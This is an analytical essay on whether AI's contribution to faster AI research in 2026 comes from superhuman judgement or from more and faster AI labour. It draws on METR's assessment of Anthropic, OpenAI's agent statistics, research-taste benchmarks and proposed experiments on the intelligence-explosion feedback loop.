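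*TASTE* is also a small test, so each model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low. It is safer to conclude that the models are worse than people at this task than to rank them. Fable 5's score rose to 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals address the same question, the models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

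The poor scores don't seem to be due to the subject matter, because AI agents have done very well at safety research when they could measure success. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had found ways to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, and that their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. One method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. These agents could try something, look at the score and try again, as the models in *TasteVal* could.

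Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar contrast in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits the idea that AI has good tactical taste but weaker strategic taste.

The results in *IdeaTaste* (2026) don't fit it so well. Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave models the research literature up to 2025, asked them for new proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on the concrete methods. But the test rewards a model for predicting what people will do. A proposal better than anything published in 2026 would get a low score, so the test can't detect taste that is better than ours.

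The speed of feedback explains more of these results than the distinction between strategic and tactical taste does. Models do well when they can try something and quickly see whether it worked. The value of a research question may not become clear for years, and until then models have little to learn from except other people's opinions.

### A proof and an enzyme

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can produce new ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checked version. The conjecture concerns problems such as finding the best way to divide a network, where exact answers are usually out of reach. It implies that for many of these problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard ones is as hard as finding an exact answer. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the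 conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*.

By her account, the AI did what no model or human did in *TasteVal*, so the absence of inventions there doesn't reflect a general limit on AI. The system must also have had good judgement about which directions were promising, because a blind search would have had too many sequences to try. Even with only two options at each of 300 steps, there would be about 10<sup>90</sup> sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

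It is harder to tell how much of the result came from judgement and how much from repeated attempts. A new construction may come from one good idea or from a thousand attempts of which 999 failed, and the finished proof would look the same. The computer check makes the second method practical, because nobody has to read the failures. To distinguish the two, OpenAI would have to report how many attempts the system made and how often a weaker model succeeded with the same computing power.

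The proof also isn't clear evidence of quality superintelligence. People had failed to prove the conjecture since 2002, but they might have succeeded with more time or more mathematicians. If they would have, the proof was a gain in speed, even if one very able system produced it.

A discovery in biology depended more clearly on the number of agents. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years of full-time work. Different agents can search different parts of a database without waiting for one another, so a large group should do well at this sort of task.

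It is less clear how much the agents achieved without people. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, people supplied some of the judgement about where to look and what counted as interesting, and the agents supplied most of the labour. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

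### What kind of work is AI research?

More minds could have replaced better ones in discovering DNA's structure. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that James Watson and Francis Crick were racing several other groups, and that anyone with the right tools would probably have found the structure within months. Researchers could test each proposed structure against X-ray images. Einstein's general theory of relativity may have needed a better mind rather than more of them. *Intermediate Superintelligence* reports a common opinion among physicists that without him the theory might have taken much longer, because the observations of the time didn't require it. A thousand physicists wouldn't have helped much if none of them had thought of looking for such a theory.

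AI research includes both sorts of work. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) describes "number-go-up" tasks, in which anyone can measure how well a solution did. Examples include making a training program faster and lowering a model's error on a fixed set of text. Laboratories can give these tasks to many AI agents, and more agents or attempts can often make up for lower ability. But someone still has to decide which numbers are worth improving, and whether a method that works on today's models will work on the next ones. Feedback on those decisions comes much later, and the evidence that AI makes them well is weaker.

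The cost of an attempt matters as much as how easy it is to check. At *TasteVal*'s price of $2.50 an hour for a chip, a thousand one-hour experiments on one chip cost $2,500, so a researcher with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success can afford to keep trying. If each experiment needs 10,000 chips for a month, it costs about $18 million, and a thousand of them cost $18 billion. A researcher with a 1 in 100 chance would need a tenth as many and save about $16 billion. Better judgement is therefore worth far more in work on the largest models than in small experiments, unless the small ones reliably predict results at full scale.

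Choosing research problems and large experiments has not so far required better judgement than people have. Human researchers make these choices today, and they have made rapid progress in AI. A laboratory that could run a million copies of its best human researcher would have the judgement as well as the labour, so it wouldn't need a superhuman mind to begin an intelligence explosion. A million copies of a system that was good only at improving measurable scores would have much less effect on the choice of research direction. They might still affect it indirectly by carrying out ten promising research programmes at once, so that people could compare the results instead of guessing which one to fund.

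## What is behind the faster AI progress of 2026?

At Anthropic, AI systems were writing most of the code by the end of 2025, and the company's models have since improved about twice as fast as before. If the AI systems' work caused the speed-up, the feedback loop between AI labour and AI progress has already begun, without general quality superintelligence. Code, experiments and test scores are easy to count, but it is much harder to work out whether labour, speed or judgement produced them.

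### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, looked for the cause from inside Anthropic. It published its results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though the companies give it free use of their models.

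METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, so that 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which could make Anthropic's scores the better guide. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is roughly twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

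METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, or to about 1.3 times if the pace is only 1.4 times what it was. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. However, METR thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

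Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research were already close to a factor of two. In August, the company said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure than two as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded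 that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

### Could larger models explain it?

A laboratory can get a better model by making it larger, without doing research any faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are larger than the earlier Opus models, and they scored much higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Mythos could explain the public models' scores, with no change in pace before or after it. But Anthropic also let METR publish the scores of unreleased models, and these keep rising faster than the old trend, which a single jump doesn't explain.

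AI progress may have both jumped and sped up. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, and the data then fit a pace 1.63 times the earlier one (*dprkay's Shortform*). If that is right, part of METR's figure of 1.9 comes from a jump that the company can't repeat every year, but most of the increase in pace remains.

New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off improvement and then got better two to three times as fast as other models. Developers were already releasing them during METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further speed-up from October 2025. But they show that one new idea can more than double the pace on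 such measures, even when people do nearly all the research.

The speed-up was larger than some close observers had expected. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

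### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per person per day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this might mean for researchers' productivity. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output then rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code would make each researcher 2.8 times as productive.

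Research also needs computing power. Kwa cites Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, with computing power fixed, the pace of research grows as researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. The table applies both formulas to Anthropic's figures.

| Period | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied output per researcher | Implied pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
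| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Doubling the pace of research would require each researcher to be about 3.5 times as productive, which would take about 12 times as much code. A large increase in code therefore implies a much smaller increase in progress.

The estimate of 2.8 depends little on how well code can replace other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, instant coding would free the half of a researcher's day spent coding, which would allow only twice as much of everything, including code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that extra code is useful even without a matching increase in other work.

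This reasoning fails if much of the code is padding. In an early 2025 METR experiment, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is wordier to the same degree, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and Kwa estimates that researchers would be only about twice as productive. People also ask AI for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves, such as a tool at METR that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

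Lines of code measure the quantity of output, so the count would be the same whether one agent worked eight times as fast as a person or eight agents worked side by side at a person's speed. Better judgement might lower the count, since a researcher who drops a bad idea early doesn't write the code to test it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the gains were in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

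### How much extra labour would it take?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Models improve through both better algorithms and more training computation. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress and computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

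Researchers also need computing power to test their algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, it takes four to nine times as much effective labour to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The last adjustment matters because extra labour has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Suppose this growth had been just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, and AI then gave a one-off boost that doubled the rate. In Jones's research equation with λ at 1, half of the extra speed would be gone in about six months. To keep the doubled rate, total research labour would have to grow 5.8-fold a year, so AI's contribution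 would have to grow 2.4-fold a year on top of the hiring.

Anthropic's staff informally say that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. But people are poor judges of this. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were badly framed. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the model used to calculate it. Under Greenblatt's rule, researchers would need to be only 3.5 times as productive for the same doubling.

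Cotra conveys the size of a tenfold boost by comparing it to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside, but the boost need not come from a gain in speed. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same boost by hiring any number of people. If λ is 0.8, it would take about 18 times as many researchers to match a tenfold gain in speed, and if λ is ½, it would take a hundred times as many. A large enough number of agents could therefore have the same effect as a gain in speed, and the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has more labour or more speed.

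### What OpenAI's agents can finish

The growth in labour is clearer in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which compared the hours worked by the company's coding agents with those worked by its research staff. Before June 2026, the agents worked fewer hours than the staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every human working day, and more researchers were running four or more agents at once. Researchers also ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown greatly over that period.

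If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have been about four times the human amount. With λ at 0.8, that would make research about three times as fast if nothing else held it back. But the value of an agent's hour depends on the task. An agent can write code much faster than a person but may be of no use in a discussion about what to study next, so its average hour could be worth more or less than a person's.

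In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October the agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

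Doubling the success rate improves quality, but not to a superhuman level, because people could already do these tasks. It also increases useful labour, since a laboratory completes twice as many tasks with the same number of attempts. The rate covers only the tasks that researchers gave to agents. As researchers learned what agents were good at, they may have handed over more suitable tasks or trusted the agents with harder ones.

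Spending on agents rose faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in the November figures. So part of the extra labour came from OpenAI buying more of it, which it could have done even if its models had stopped improving, for as long as it had the money and chips.

The agents' judgement seems to have contributed much less. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and that people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents may still have used a lot of small-scale judgement, such as when working out why an experiment had crashed. OpenAI's support teams received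 fewer questions during the year, and one stopped holding office hours.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons measure what the finished models can do. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

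A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the model works. The model might finish in one hour, or it might run many attempts in parallel, so the measure can't separate speed from labour. Longer horizons show that the models have improved, since a system that often makes mistakes will rarely get through a long task. But longer horizons are a result of AI research, so they don't show what made the research faster.

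The models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI ability, a task its own researchers do, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the contrast between *TasteVal* and *TASTE*, in which models did well when they could measure the results of their choices and badly when they couldn't. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

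### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued in September that the feedback loop is too weak for an explosion, even if AI did all the research by itself. Naam, a writer on technology who is usually an optimist about it, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. The case against an explosion goes roughly as follows:

1. AI is superhuman in some narrow areas, but real AI research is harder than the tests suggest.
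2. Impressive figures for AI's contribution translate into much smaller gains in progress.
3. There are no signs that progress is accelerating.
4. Keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources, because ideas get harder to find. Better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down.
5. On the best current data, the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away.

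Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and says that better data or a breakthrough could change the conclusion.

Eight times as much code at Anthropic implies research less than twice as fast, which supports the second point. The fourth point also holds up well. If staff growth alone used to keep the pace of progress steady, AI's contribution has to more than double every year to keep progress at twice its former pace.

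METR's findings count against Naam's third point. If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, progress had accelerated by September, although nobody outside the company could see the full acceleration. Naam would be nearly right if METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, were correct. But the central estimate is well above that, and Epoch AI had already found some acceleration in public models.

The fifth point is harder to test. A feedback loop that is five times too weak to sustain itself can be compared to Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor. Each improvement in AI would speed up research enough to bring another a fifth as large, then another a twenty-fifth as large, and so on, for a total of 1.25 times the original improvement. If the loop were ten times too weak, the total would be 1.11 times. On this reading of Naam's figure, feedback adds at most a quarter to the progress that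 people, chips and money would have produced anyway.

METR's estimate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast looks far too large for such a weak loop, but both could be right because they measure different things. When a laboratory spends four times as much on agents, all their extra work counts as AI's contribution, but only the part that results from better or cheaper models is feedback. The rest is closer to hiring more staff. A weak loop and a large increase in spending could therefore double the pace of progress for a while. The redacted evidence may be the only way to tell how much each contributed at Anthropic.

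Other estimates put the loop closer to the threshold than Naam does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 per cent per index point, where 15 per cent is needed, so the loop would have to be less than twice as strong as it is. The estimates of r for software are also less pessimistic, and many are close to 1 or above it. Naam's claim that the loop isn't yet strong enough therefore has better support than the claim that it is five to ten times too weak.

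### Faster progress without a superintelligence

None of these systems is a general quality superintelligence, which could do what people can't in nearly every field. AI may have reached superhuman quality in parts of mathematics, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that a person could do in two to four hours, and the models METR tested couldn't design a test that its researchers would use.

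If METR is right about the cause, AI systems that are worse than people at important parts of research have still made research as a whole faster. This rules out the strongest version of the quality requirement, which holds that AI can't speed up AI research until it surpasses human minds. It doesn't rule out the version most people would defend. Someone who thinks only better minds could drive an explosion can accept that cheap coding labour doubles the pace of research, and still expect progress to slow once agents have taken over all the work that doesn't need unusual insight.

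The speed-up doesn't clearly support the labour-and-speed view either, because the AI systems also became more capable. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents became twice as likely to finish a task of two to four hours on their own. A million copies of a model from early 2025 would probably not have had the same effect. The evidence fits a mixed explanation, in which better models made it worthwhile to use far more labour, and people supplied most of the judgement about where to direct it.

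Doubling the pace is also a one-off gain, not an explosion, unless the pace keeps rising. METR's figure of 1.9 compares two average rates, so it can't show whether the pace has kept rising since October 2025. Cotra thinks the pace could keep rising, and calculates that extending the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. For the pace to keep rising, better models would have to add to research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and keep doing so after spending on agents stops multiplying.

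## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

The quality requirement and the labour-and-speed view both fit the faster progress of 2026, because the laboratories improved their models and also ran far more copies of them. The views differ on what would happen if a laboratory kept its current model and ran ever more copies of it. Progress would soon slow down if the quality requirement is right, but would keep accelerating if the labour-and-speed view is right, because the copies would keep finding ways to run still more copies.

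### Rival predictions

| What a laboratory does | Quality requirement | Labour-and-speed view |
|---|---|---|
| Adds copies of a fixed model | Research output soon levels off | Output keeps rising, with λ roughly constant |
| Runs the fixed model faster | The same discoveries come sooner, then stop | Discoveries keep coming as long as experiments keep up |
| Switches to a better model at the same cost | Progress jumps, by more than any number of old copies could achieve | Progress speeds up, but enough old copies could do the same |
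| Keeps ability flat and spends every efficiency gain on more or faster AI researchers | Doublings of efficiency take longer and longer | Each doubling takes less time than the last |

The bottom row describes what would be the most direct test, but we can't expect to see it in the laboratories, because no company would keep using an old model for research when it had a better one.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several experts, including the mathematician Terence Tao, had remarked that AI was contributing to research but picking only the low-hanging fruit. More robots of the same height would clear the lower branches sooner and then have nothing left within reach. If an intelligence explosion requires higher-quality AI, copies of a fixed model should likewise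 make the easier discoveries sooner and then stall. For more labour and speed to be enough, the copies would have to develop methods that let them solve harder problems, as robots might build ladders to reach higher branches.

In AI research, a ladder might be a better agent program, or scaffold. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a better system around the same model can overcome a limit. Before any test, the two sides would have to agree on whether such a system counts as better quality. It seems fair to count it as labour if copies of the unchanged model built the system, just as ordinary people invented writing.

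The two predictions could easily look the same in a small test. The table compares research output when λ stays at 0.8 with output that can never exceed eleven times that of a single agent.

| Number of agents | λ stays at 0.8 | Output levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 10.9 |

With ten agents, the two columns are close enough for chance to hide the difference. With a thousand, no one could confuse them.

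Even if progress clearly levelled off, that wouldn't prove that the agents lacked quality, because they might have run out of chips for experiments. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which extra labour can only partly replace experiments, so an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress only about 30 times as fast. A laboratory could find out whether chips or quality was lacking by giving the agents more chips and, separately, replacing the agents with a better model. If only the extra chips restored progress, lack of quality would not have been the cause.

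### Better models are also cheaper and faster

A new model might succeed at twice the share of tasks it attempts, cost half as much per attempt and work twice as fast as the old one. For the same money, a laboratory could then attempt twice as many tasks, complete four times as many and get each result in half the time. If research sped up threefold, no one could tell from that figure alone how much came from better work, more work or faster work.

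Cunningham and colleagues suggest a formula for trading quality against numbers:

**effective AI labour = K × C<sup>γ</sup>**

γ (gamma) is how much the ability of AI researchers (C) counts relative to their number (K). Based on an older Epoch AI study, γ is estimated at 0.15–0.3 when C is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point on the index then has the same effect as 16 to 35 per cent more AI researchers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of the newer model should match between 11 and 120 copies of the older one.

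The estimate of γ is shaky because it combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models. The formula also assumes that enough copies can always match a better model. The two sides disagree about exactly this, so testing the formula would help tell their views apart. If even ten thousand copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do research that one copy of Opus 4.8 can, the formula would have failed in the way that those who think higher quality is required would predict.

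The measured benefit of a better model may also depend partly on the agent program that runs it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on the same task and budget. Replacing the model GLM-5.3 Flash with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash raised the score by 0.0095 in one agent program, by 0.0062 in another and by only 0.0003 in a third. The best-scoring program also differed between the two models. This pattern was noticed only after the data were collected, so it needs a new test. If it holds, a comparison that uses a single agent program could make the same upgrade look important or negligible, depending on the program chosen.

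Past progress offers a rough test of the prediction about jumps. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic one, to its measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On the three measures that had accelerated, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a lower, flatter one for other models. This looks more like the arrival of a better kind of model than like smooth acceleration. The quality requirement predicts such a jump, but reasoning models also do much more computation per answer, so the jump could have come from more thinking as well as better thinking.

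Comparing the months after a new model with the months after a new data centre has a similar problem. On the labour-and-speed view, research should speed up as soon as the data centre opens, because the laboratory can run more copies of the model it has. On the quality requirement, most of the gain should wait for the next model. But laboratories also use new chips to train new models, and the chips may release gains from earlier research. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an AI system's ability is

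**C = min(A, T) × T**

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. If both start at 10, C is 100. Researchers who raise A to 40 change nothing at first, because T is still 10. When a new data centre doubles T to 20, C rises to 400, though without the better algorithms it would have reached only 200. Anyone who compared ability before and after the opening would credit the chips with the whole gain.

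### Changing one thing at a time

Existing data are unlikely to separate these effects. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

A laboratory could set several teams of agents to work on the same training program, with the same chips for experiments and the same deadline. A baseline team might have ten copies of an older model. Three other teams would get ten times as much money to spend on agents:

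- One team runs a hundred copies of the older model.
- One team runs the original ten copies faster.
- One team runs a better and more expensive model.

The laboratory would repeat this with larger and larger budgets, because a win for the better model at one budget would show only that it was the best use of that budget. A lead that kept growing however much the other teams spent would support the quality requirement, while the labour-and-speed view would gain support if the teams with more copies or more speed kept up as budgets grew.

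Copies do best on tasks where a quick score identifies the successful attempts, so a test that used only such tasks would favour labour. The teams should also have to choose research directions whose value becomes clear only later.

The same experiment would measure λ. If a hundred agents make 6.3 times as much progress as ten, λ is 0.8, and if they make 3.2 times as much, λ is 0.5. The comparison has to be short, because a larger team uses up the easy ideas sooner and would look worse over a long period even if its members never duplicated work. The laboratory could run one version in which experimental chips grow in step with the number of agents and another in which they stay fixed, to see how much of the loss comes from agents waiting for chips.

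To measure β for a fixed model, the laboratory could start identical teams of agents from programs at different stages of development. Suppose a team needs one month to double the efficiency of an early program, and two months to double the efficiency of a later one that is already four times as efficient. Efficiency has doubled twice between the two programs, and the next doubling takes twice as long, so β is ½. An explosion at fixed ability would be possible, at least over that range, if λ were 0.8, but not if it were 0.4. The agents must not know how people improved the early program, or they could repeat those improvements from memory and make the early doublings look too easy.

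A laboratory could also try the loop on a small scale. Agents would work only on making their own fixed model run on less compute, and the laboratory would use the compute saved to run more agents. If the number of agents doubled faster each time, that would be a small labour explosion. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the software might be close to its limits.

### Parts of the test that researchers have run

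Nobody appears to have run the whole experiment, but researchers have run parts of it. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents that used different strategies but all ran on GPT-5.4. Each agent made three attempts at 18 tasks, with 100 steps per attempt. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) instead compared seven models inside one agent program, running each model three times on 36 tasks. A study that tried every model with every strategy could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the strategy, and it could add the number of agents as a third variable.

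*LLM-IDEA* (2026) compared one agent with a team of five running on the same model. Each had twenty minutes to work out the layers of a hidden force law, and the score was the number of layers correct before the first mistake. In all eight pairs of runs, the team scored three and the single agent scored one. But the team called the model 92 to 169 times per run, compared with 10 to 14 for the single agent. The comparison therefore shows what a laboratory could gain in a fixed time by adding agents, but not whether it would gain anything for the same money. The measure also exaggerates the gap, since the team got four of the six layers right overall and the single agent got three.

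Extra time seems to have helped people more than it helped earlier AI systems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time limits were short, but worse when they were long. If the quality requirement holds, a weak model should show this pattern, because it soon finds what it can and then stalls. But the paper describes these tests as dated, and newer models might keep making progress for longer.

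*Scientist World* (2026) seems to support the quality view more strongly. AI systems tried to improve on published research methods in ten test environments, all with the same computing budget. The computing time and number of steps they used explained at most 2 per cent of the variation in scores, while separate ratings of research quality had a correlation of 0.89 with the scores. The best models therefore scored higher because they did better research, not because they used more time or steps. But the shared budget limited how much time and steps could vary, and a weak model may take many steps because it is stuck. The result can't show what a weak model would achieve with a hundred times the budget.

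An experiment with a separate judge of ideas comes closer to changing only judgement. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) added a model that predicts which candidate programs are worth running, since an agent can propose far more than it can test. With it, agents matched in about 15 hours what unaided agents achieved in 24, so better selection made them about 1.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.8, about 1.8 times as many agents and experiments would have had the same effect. A feasible amount of extra labour could therefore make up for a modest difference in judgement, much as extra thinking did in *TasteVal*. Nobody has yet measured whether much larger differences would require an impossible amount.

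### Better products and better improvers

Most of these studies measure how good a research result is, but in an intelligence explosion each round must also leave the system better at producing the next improvement. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the part that proposes, tests and selects changes the *improver*. An improver can produce a long series of better agents without getting any better at improving them.

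To test an improver, Liu and colleagues recommend giving the old and new versions the same starting system and the same budget, and then comparing the gains. They report two such tests:

| System | Gain or score with the new improver | With the old improver |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRSI-v1, second round | gain of 7.2 points | gain of 4.9 points |
| MetaRSI-v1, total over five rounds | gain of 26.2 points | gain of 20.7 points |
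| AIDE², final score | about 0.780 | about 0.782 |

MetaRSI-v1 revises the rules it uses to choose changes to its data, model and agent program. The revised rules produced larger gains than the original ones, though the comparison leaves out the resources used to revise them. But gains shrank from round to round under both sets of rules, so the system became better at improving itself without beginning to accelerate. AIDE² produced a better research agent, but when that agent took over improving research agents, it did no better than the original improver. Three runs on each side are too few to rule out a small difference. Skill at research may therefore be partly separate from skill at improving research agents, a possibility that Chalmers's proportionality argument would have to rule out.

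For another measure, called *improvement@k*, each improver starts from the same agent and creates k candidate successors. Researchers select the best candidate using one set of tests and measure its gain on another. They could use this measure to compare labour with quality. If the gain kept growing as k rose from ten to a thousand, the extra attempts would be useful. If it levelled off, and a better model achieved a larger gain with ten attempts, quality would matter more. Liu and colleagues warn that equal numbers of candidates needn't cost the same, so the comparison would also have to match spending.

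### Is fast progress a sign of feedback?

According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation has to be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concludes from METR's report that it already has. The threshold is useful for judging danger, but meeting it wouldn't tell the two views apart, because the pace could be doubled by a million mediocre agents or by one brilliant one.

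A fast pace also doesn't show that progress is self-reinforcing. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. The number is the gain in later research productivity from each improvement in AI, divided by the loss in productivity as ideas get harder to find. If an improvement adds 6 per cent and harder ideas take away 5 per cent, the number is 1.2. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

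In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers or more chips speed up progress without changing this number, so progress can be fast even when the number is below 1. Progress can also look ordinary when the number is above 1. At 1.2, for example, the effect of a small improvement grows by at most a fifth per cycle, so with half-year cycles it would take more than six years to grow tenfold.

Burtsev also gives an example in which feedback brings superintelligence forward from 96 years to 74, even though its reproduction number always stays below 1, so it never sustains itself. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the model, not to forecast dates, but they show why a large contribution from AI isn't sufficient evidence of an explosion.

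A test inside one company could also miss a feedback loop that runs through several. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each improvement at one also leads to 0.5 further improvements at the other. Neither could sustain the feedback alone, but their combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. A test would therefore also need to measure how quickly ideas spread between companies through publications, staff moves and shared models.

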